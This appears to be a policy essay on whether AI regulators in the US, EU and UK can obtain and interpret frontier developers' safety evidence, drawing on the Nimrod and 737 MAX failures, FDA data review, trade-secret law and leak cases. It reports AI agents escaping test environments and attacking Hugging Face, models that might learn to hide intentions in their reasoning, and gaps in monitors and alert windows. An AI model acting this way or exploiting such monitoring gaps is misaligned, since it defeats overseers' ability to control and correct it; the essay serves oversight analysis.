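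The monitoring evidence has other weaknesses. A monitor that catches 99 of 100 planted attempts could still miss about 5% in the long run. People can also plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that appeared when staff used a long-running model internally and that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and wrote new tests. Someone reading the earlier test results would have missed the problem even if every result was accurate.

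A monitor also has to alert staff early enough for them to act. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Together, these two periods could leave a fast agent running for an hour. An examiner who had worked in a security control room would ask what the agent could do in that hour and who answers alerts overnight.

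OpenAI's guidelines could make the examiner's job easier. Someone else at the company must look for flaws in the case, separately estimate the risk, and present both in a "dissent report". The training team must reply, and then senior leaders, each with a veto, review the case. A regulator with few experts would do well to ask for the dissent report first, because a well-informed insider has already looked for the weak points. But its author works for the company and may go easier on colleagues than an outsider would.

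Nobody can yet look up the answers to most of these questions the way an engineer examining a bridge can look up the strength of steel. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lack of stable scientific consensus" on the risks of frontier AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate over frontier AI safety cases "nascent". Two competent examiners might therefore read the same safety case and disagree about whether it was good enough.

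### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases have also failed in industries that understood their machines much better. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the aircraft's safety case had not exposed the danger.

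The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and the technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Nimrods had flown for 30 years, so the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the case as a "tick-box" exercise.

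BAE left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ gave its support without reading the reports properly. An adviser who read the entries would not have needed to know much about aircraft to notice that so many lacked a conclusion.

Finding the hot pipe took practical knowledge. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave criticised the ministry for habitually paying consultants who knew little about operating an aircraft and might never have visited one. He also complained that long, obscurely worded documents hid the major hazards among minor ones. A regulator could make the same mistake by hiring consultants who had never run an AI agent or read its logs.

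Sujan et al. (2016), who studied safety cases in several industries, cite research that found little evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee companies. This is a stronger reason to test the claims in a safety case directly than to abandon safety cases, because without one the regulator has to guess why the company believes its system is safe.

### How many insiders understand the records

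People who doubt that regulators can interpret the material often add that hardly anyone at the developers can either. No developer has published how many of its staff can, so the evidence is indirect.

Companies deliberately divide up their information. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used "tenting", which allowed staff to discuss a secret project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been told about it. 卜 reports that OpenAI's September guidelines let employees apply for the raw transcripts during an investigation of serious misbehaviour, which suggests that most employees don't normally have them. The company also accused the three researchers it dismissed in October of sharing sensitive information without following its procedures, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

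Some knowledge is also limited to very few people. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn, had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. A successor can read the reports but may not know which doubts he left out.

An employee who lacks permission to read a file may still be able to understand it. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned senior executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees understood the problem but lacked the authority to fix it.

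Outsiders can follow difficult evidence too, if a developer explains it. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally rewarded some models partly on the basis of their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions there, and published an analysis of the consequences. Staff at Redwood Research, a small nonprofit, worked through that analysis and mostly agreed with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Discussions with OpenAI employees informed the review.

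The claim is therefore only partly right. Few people see the whole record, and different teams hold parts of it, but the skills needed to interpret each part are more common than that suggests. A regulator could hire several people with those skills. To understand how the parts fit together, these experts would still need to see every part and talk to the teams that produced them.

### When models do the work and rate it

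Insiders may come to understand less of the record as developers hand more of the work to their models. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Employees may still have understood the work Claude led, but an employee who supervised an experiment may know much less about it than one who built it.

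OpenAI similarly relies on models for safety. Its monitors scan a model's activity as it produces each token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and why. According to Help Net Security, the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. If an examiner asks why the system dismissed a particular alarm, another model may have written the only available explanation. METR's investigators had this problem after the attack on Hugging Face, when their own analysis agents often accepted the attackers' account of events.

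People can check a sample of an automated investigator's verdicts by hand. Suppose the investigator has marked 100,000 transcripts as harmless, and an examiner reads 300 of them, picked at random, and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of the transcripts contained misbehaviour, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The examiner can therefore be fairly confident that the share is below 1%. Reading the sample would take one person about four weeks, at half an hour per transcript.

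Reading a sample of transcripts works only if the reader recognises misbehaviour. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check whether it had booked the right flight, but it might have made a serious mistake along the way that only someone who looked at every step would notice. A 1% sample of 100,000 transcripts still means reading 1,000 of them, and it can't rule out a rare disaster.

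### Money, staff and pay

Four weeks of reading is a lot for the American unit, CAISI. Its $10 million budget would pay for 40 technical employees, assuming each cost $250,000 a year including overheads, and leave nothing for computing. The unit has also struggled to keep a director. AP reported that one was dismissed within days of being hired in April and that the next resigned after a few months.

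Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the unit in law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient". Roll Call reported that he proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the unit could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, so the unit could get less than either figure.

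UK AISI has reported funding of £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies and universities, and has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. But Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief scientist, has since left that post, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. His career shows that a government can recruit someone who understands frontier models but can't count on keeping them.

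The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and officials who promote European AI, so the number who can examine a model is much smaller. The office hires many of its technical specialists on temporary EU contracts, whose pay scales apply across the EU's institutions and are far below what AI companies offer. To help fill the gap, it sought contractors in 2025, for about €9 million, to work on the risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over models. Contractors can run tests well, but the office still needs its own staff who can judge their reports, as the British defence ministry found with the Nimrod aircraft.

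UK AISI has the largest technical staff of these bodies but no legal power over developers. The body that does have legal power probably has far fewer people who can use what it obtains. CAISI has no such power and a smaller technical staff than UK AISI.

Pay explains part of the shortage. Most American civil servants' salaries are capped at about $197,000, while Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised research jobs at over $300,000, not counting shares. Governments will rarely outbid developers for people who have trained frontier models, but they don't need such people for every task. A competent statistician could have stopped the official from saying that Mythos Preview was twice as good, and a patient reader of transcripts could have explained most of METR's three figures. Regulators need a few people who have worked at a developer, mainly to judge training evidence and to know what to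 ask for, and a larger number with more ordinary skills.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, had legal powers, an experienced workforce and decades of practice, but it failed to understand an important part of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

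Boeing originally designed MCAS to make small adjustments in unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the system to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Flight-test staff at the FAA knew about the change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not.

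In 2019, an international panel of aviation experts reviewed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. It concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments that went to separate groups of people, which made it hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. About 1,500 of them worked on such tasks, overseen by a few dozen FAA staff. The panel found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

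An AI regulator could fail in the same way. Its cyber expert might read the hacking results, its machine-learning expert the training details and its lawyer the safety case, without any of them noticing that a late change in training had undermined an early test. Assigning one person to follow each important change through all the documents would help, as would requiring the developer to resubmit its analysis whenever the model changes.

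The FAA's lack of understanding was only part of the problem. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and expertise can't completely protect a regulator from a company that lies. The FAA also didn't always act on what it did understand. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later.

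### Reanalysing drug trials

America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a more encouraging example. A company that wants to sell a new drug must normally submit data on individual patients as well as its conclusions. The agency's statisticians rerun the main analyses and try others, and its doctors can go back to individual case records. An AI regulator would be doing roughly the same if it received every transcript and scored the tests again.

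The practice has changed conclusions. In 2000 a medical journal published a large trial of the painkiller celecoxib (Celebrex), which seemed to harm the stomach less than older drugs. The article covered six months of treatment. FDA reviewers had the longer results, in which the advantage in serious ulcer complications had disappeared. Even an expert could not have discovered this from the article, because it omitted the later results.

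Experts can disagree about how to interpret raw data. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, examined case records from a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and concluded that the company's researchers had missed heart problems among patients who took it. Other specialists at the agency disagreed about how much this mattered. A team at Duke University later reassessed the trial's records and largely confirmed the original result, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug in 2013. Marciniak's expert reading was probably wrong, but the agency could correct it because other people could examine the same records.

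The FDA can afford this work because the industry pays for much of it. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million, over two-fifths of CAISI's yearly budget. Such fees can make an agency too eager to please the companies it charges, as critics of the FDA have warned for decades. But the law sets the fee, and a company can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator, so the FDA depends less on any one company than a private AI auditor does on its client.

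Drug companies also have to send most trial data in standard electronic formats, so reviewers don't have to decode each company's files. AI testing has an early equivalent in Inspect, a free tool from UK AISI that records test runs in a common log format, but no law requires developers to use it. Not all drug regulators routinely reanalyze trial data. The European Medicines Agency long relied mainly on companies' own analyses and began a pilot project with raw patient data only in 2022.

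AI is harder to examine than a drug. A drug's chemistry stays the same during the review, but a developer may replace its model while the examiners are still reading. Drug companies normally have to state before a trial how they will judge success, whereas an AI developer can decide how to score cheating after it has seen the results. The FDA also takes about a year to review an ordinary application, while the June executive order offers the American government at most 30 days of early access to a new model. A regulator could still adopt the most useful practice from drug review, which is to make the developer write down its tests and scoring rules before it runs the tests, so that examiners can check the results against them.

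## What the law lets regulators demand and what it protects

The FDA can demand patient data because no company may sell a new drug in America without its approval. No AI regulator has that much power. The European Union comes closest, since it can demand a developer's documents and access to its model, and fine a company that refuses. California and New York make developers report to the state, and an Illinois law will require audits from 2028. The US federal government still relies on agreements, though several bills in Congress would change that.

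The table compares three of these laws with the American AI Security Act, the bill by Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must hand over | Technical documentation and anything else needed to check compliance | Incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | Incident reports | Access to the model; information on training, safety tests and release plans |
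| Can officials test the model? | Yes | No | No | Yes, through the NSA |
| Can they appoint outside experts? | Yes | No | No | Not reported |
| What may the developer redact? | No right to keep trade secrets from the Commission | Trade secrets and security details, in published documents | Much as in California | Not reported |
| What does refusal cost? | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The release would generally have to wait |
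| Status in early December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Before two House committees |

### Documents and models in the European Union

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's design, how they trained it, where the data came from and how much computing power it took. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also document their safety tests and the results. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request all of this and "any additional information" it needs to judge whether the company complies. The request must state a purpose and a deadline, and the company "shall supply" the material.

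Most developers of the riskiest models also send documents without waiting for a request, because they have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Each signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, a report on that model, using the European Commission's secure platform, EU SEND. Signatories agree not to redact these copies unless national-security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary.

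For each relevant test, the model report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model received and produced. These samples are more useful than a score alone, but if a model misbehaves in one run out of ten, five random samples will include none of the misbehavior about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office can request more samples, and should do so for most tests.

If documents are not enough to judge compliance, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through an API, an interface for sending inputs to a model and receiving its outputs.

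The detailed rules go much further. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, allows the Commission to request access to a model's weights and the computers it runs on, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. This access may include "all levels of access granted to employees". On paper, this covers nearly everything an examiner would want to do with a model at the deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues proposed. Training data is not on the list, but the Commission could request details of it under Article 91.

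The regulation also lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging of what the examiners do. Otherwise the developer could read the examiners' prompts, work out what worried them, and fix only that.

The most obvious gap is that neither article gives the Commission the power to interview a developer's staff or enter its offices. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office has such powers over certain AI systems, meaning products built on a model, but describes none for the models themselves. METR's investigators at OpenAI spoke to nine researchers. A European examiner could ask for similar conversations, but the company could refuse.

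### Who may examine a model for the Commission

The Commission may appoint outside experts from its scientific panel or after an open call. Under the implementing regulation, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an appointment, but they must explain why the expert does not meet the legal criteria.

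The rule on experts' contracts with developers is sensible but will be awkward to apply, because the people who know most about examining frontier models learned by working with developers, usually under contract. METR, for example, has staff inside Anthropic. The Commission must take such contracts into account, but they don't automatically disqualify an expert. It could still appoint METR to examine another company's model, but it would have to explain why it trusted the result.

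### Secrets, redactions and fines in Europe

A developer cannot withhold a document from the Commission on the grounds that it contains a trade secret. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone working for it to keep such material, including source code, confidential. They may ask only for what they strictly need, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information goes to smaller audiences under a duty of confidentiality. The authorities see the detail, companies that build on a model get what they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

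Once the Commission opens formal proceedings and somebody else wants to see the file, the Commission can make the developer justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every removal. If the developer doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. This procedure makes it harder for companies to obstruct the Act by claiming secrecy for a system's basic functions, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) had warned they could. The Commission can also release a real secret if an overriding interest justifies it, but it must give the owner at least a week to object.

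The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or denies access to a model. The ceiling is the same for breaking the Act's safety rules, so a company that expected its documents to prove a serious breach might gain little by handing them over. The threat of losing the European market probably matters more than the fines. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and in urgent cases it can block one before opening proceedings if it finds prima facie evidence of an infringement.

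### The first requests

Until August, the EU depended on developers to offer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no access. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe. But the Commission's guidance calls informal discussions with developers a "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough.

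The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely because he represents developers before the office and 29 August was a Saturday.

The Commission sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked leading developers about safety, security, outside testing and how they monitored their models after release. It sent the other to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. On 1 September the Commission said it had contacted more than 30 companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported, but it did not name them. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese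 firms were among them, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

The requests were probably binding, as dpa reported, although they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and has to answer only when the Commission adopts a formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction in the AI Act's rules for AI systems. But Article 91, which covers models, has only one kind of request, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with it.

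A right to demand documents is of limited use to a regulator that doesn't know which documents exist. The replies did not give the Commission a full picture, and on 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

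According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The Commission has started to build this capacity. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself.

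On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The Commission is not publicly known to have used its power to evaluate a model, imposed a fine or issued an emergency order under these rules.

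### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the matter the first test of the rules. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing at the time.

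The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

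If the courts sided with the companies, the Commission could still examine a model on sale, but it might have no right to records of how an earlier version behaved in testing.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, as well as a report each time they release a new model. They may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

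The state gets a little more information than the public does. Every three months or so, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, so the state learns something about models that nobody outside the company can use. But the developer writes the summary and can leave out an awkward result without having to redact anything. The law doesn't give officials the power to test a model or send in an expert.

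Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the attack on Hugging Face did neither. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack, though lawyers could dispute this, because another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

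SB 53 exempts these incident reports and risk summaries from California's public-records law. The office must limit access to the reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, a rule also used for classified information. The office may send incident reports to the Legislature after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but the law does not specify whether legislators' aides may read them.

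The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a trivial amount for a company with tens of billions in revenue. No penalty under the law is publicly known, though Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating the test incidents.

An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. Two other California bills aimed to build up outside assessment. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and given developers with a certificate a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Neither bill gave officials a right to inspect developers, and neither became law in 2025. The legislative session ended on 30 November 2026, so either bill would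 have to be reintroduced if the governor had not signed it by then.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, follows California's approach. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has long experience holding companies' confidential records, but probably little experience reading test logs. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to comply with its main duties yet.

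Illinois's SB 315 requires the audits that California left out, but not until 2028. Their value to the state will depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether officials get the full report or only its conclusions.

Congress could replace all three laws before then. Representative Lori Trahan's office said a federal bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

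### The bills in Congress

The House bill to put CAISI into law has advanced furthest. It would rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and the Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call. By mid-September it had not reached the House floor, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a December vote on a combined package. Nothing in Roll Call's account suggests that the bill would require developers to share anything they now share voluntarily.

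Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their models, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license those organisations, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. In September the bill was waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

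The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the government the most direct access, through NSA reviews before release. A developer would need another review after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days to complete a review, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk reports that the bill has gone to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

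Supporters of the deadline can argue that it stops the government from blocking a product by doing nothing. Under FDA rules, a company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. The 30-day rule suits a small trial that the agency can halt at any time. Releasing an AI model is more like selling the drug, since millions of people may use the model within days, and a developer that publishes the weights can't take them back.

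Much also depends on when the 30 days begin. If they begin with the first submission, a developer could send incomplete records, answer questions slowly and release the model on day 61. The FDA avoids this problem by refusing to accept incomplete applications. MeriTalk's account of the bill does not describe a similar rule.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety laws and finds some Republican support for them, but considers the timing uncertain under a divided government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to protect their own jurisdictions, some incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against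 a separate AI committee.

### Trade secrets in government files

The law distinguishes between disclosing a trade secret to a regulator and publishing it, though developers often speak as if the two were the same. A company can show a trade secret to an agency in confidence and still own it, just as it can with an employee under contract, but publication permanently ends the secret's protection.

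In the United States, the main protection for company secrets is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905). A federal employee who breaks it can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. The law covers a company's processes, operations and "style of work" as well as its formulas. It would plainly apply to a CAISI tester who told a rival how OpenAI trains its models.

Section 1905 has two limits that matter for AI. It mostly covers federal employees, so a private assessor or a state official has to be bound by a contract or another law. A company also cannot sue under it, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), but it can ask a court to overturn an agency's decision to release its information. Developers usually have the chance to do so because agencies normally warn a company before they publish material it has marked as confidential.

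The business exemption in the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". Agencies once had to show that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped that test. Commercial information is now exempt if the company customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. Nearly everything a developer gives CAISI under a confidentiality agreement would qualify.

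The exemption covers only information "obtained from a person." If CAISI runs its own test and records a score, the score comes from the government, not the developer. The exemption would protect the confidential settings in the report, but might not protect the result. Agencies can also withhold the result by classifying it, and if they did the work under a cooperative research agreement, a separate statute lets them keep commercially sensitive results secret for up to five years. Even so, an official who says that trade-secret law forbids the release of CAISI's scores is probably overstating it.

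The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people from liability if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An OpenAI employee who gave the same information to a private evaluator such as METR could not safely rely on this protection, which is a practical reason to have some examiners who work for the state.

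### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided how this applies to company secrets in an agency's files. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety studies that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It sued after a 1978 law let the agency publish much of this data and use it to assess competitors' products.

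The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether disclosing it amounted to a taking depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and that expectation depended on the law in force at the time.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
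| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it destroyed the data's value |
| After September 1978 | Notice that the agency could use and publish the data | No |

The general Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee confidentiality for the earliest data, since it forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorise. Even for data from the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the agency from publishing and could only claim compensation afterwards.

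If the same reasoning applies to AI, a developer's claim for compensation would depend more on when it submitted information than on how sensitive the information was. If Congress ordered CAISI to publish all the settings and methods it had received under promises of confidentiality, the developers would have a strong claim. They would have a much weaker claim over anything they submitted after Congress announced that future submissions would become public.

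The Court reasoned that Monsanto gave up its secrets in exchange for a benefit, the right to sell pesticides, which are dangerous products. Later cases complicate that reasoning. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisins, the Court said that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit that the government can grant on such terms. A developer would argue that its model is like the raisins. The government would reply that it is more like a pesticide, which seems the better comparison for a model that can attack a power grid, but a court might not agree about every chatbot.

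In 2002 a federal appeals court also struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists. In December 2025 xAI sued California, making a similar argument against AB 2013, a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

These cases are about publication or use by competitors. They give a developer little ground for refusing to show a test log to a regulator's own experts, who must keep it confidential, because the secret keeps its value as long as the experts don't disclose it.

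## Whether wider access lets secrets out

The main argument against showing more secret material to congressional aides or a regulator's experts is that anyone who reads a secret report can repeat it. This argument is harder to judge because nobody has reliable figures on how often aides and examiners leak, or how often the members, officials and engineers who already have the material do. But the known cases give some idea of where leaks come from.

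### Known disclosures in Washington

The largest known leaks of American secrets came from the executive branch and its contractors. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Edward Snowden worked for an NSA contractor. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret reports on the war in Ukraine to an online chat group and received a 15-year sentence in 2024. Documents on Israel's preparations to strike Iran appeared online in October 2024. JNS's *FBI confirms probe into leaked intel on IAF Iran strike prep* reported that investigators suspected a government insider, and Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, later pleaded guilty.

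Members of Congress have disclosed secrets too, sometimes on purpose. In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli, who sat on the House intelligence committee, revealed that a Guatemalan officer linked to two killings had been on the CIA's payroll. The House did not punish him. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after letting a reporter read a confidential but unclassified draft report. In 1976 somebody gave the journalist Daniel Schorr a House committee's report on the intelligence agencies, which the House had voted to keep secret. A House investigation never identified the source, so that leak is not evidence against either members or staff.

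The best-known criminal case against a congressional employee is that of James Wolfe, the Senate intelligence committee's director of security for more than 28 years. He received and looked after the classified documents that agencies sent to the committee. In 2017, FBI agents who were looking for the source of classified information in a news article asked him about his contacts with reporters.

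Wolfe pleaded guilty in October 2018 to one count of making a false statement to the FBI. According to *Former U.S. Senate Employee Sentenced to Prison Term on False Statements Charge* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia), he had lied about giving reporters information that was unclassified but not public. He had told one reporter about a witness the committee had subpoenaed. He also admitted lying about his contacts with three other reporters, one of whom had helped write the article. A judge sentenced him to two months in prison and fined him $7,500.

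Wolfe broke the committee's confidence and lied about it, but prosecutors never charged him with disclosing classified information, so it is wrong to cite him as an aide convicted of leaking state secrets. His case is also a poor argument for members-only briefings, because a committee that excluded every other aide would still need someone to receive and store the documents.

### The inspector general's review

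Investigators noticed Wolfe's contacts while looking into articles published in the spring and summer of 2017. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024) examined four of these leak investigations. In two of them, both about articles in The Washington Post, prosecutors demanded the phone and email records of two members of Congress and 43 people, not counting Wolfe, who had been congressional aides at the time. Except in one aide's case, prosecutors asked only who had contacted whom and when, not what they had said.

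Both members were Democrats. Of the aides, 21 worked for Democrats, 20 for Republicans and two in nonpartisan posts. The inspector general found no evidence that the career prosecutors who demanded these records had acted for political reasons. The department charged nobody with leaking classified information in any of the four investigations and has closed them all.

In the first Post investigation, about 155 people had or might have had access to the leaked information. They included 22 aides and at least six members of Congress, who had read some of it at the Justice Department's invitation. Within hours, one of the article's authors asked the FBI for comment on related information, so investigators turned from the executive branch to Congress. In the second investigation, "substantially more than 200 individuals" had access. For that leak and some related ones, investigators interviewed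 more than 96 current and former officials and reviewed more than 75,000 text messages from FBI phones. They again found no one to charge.

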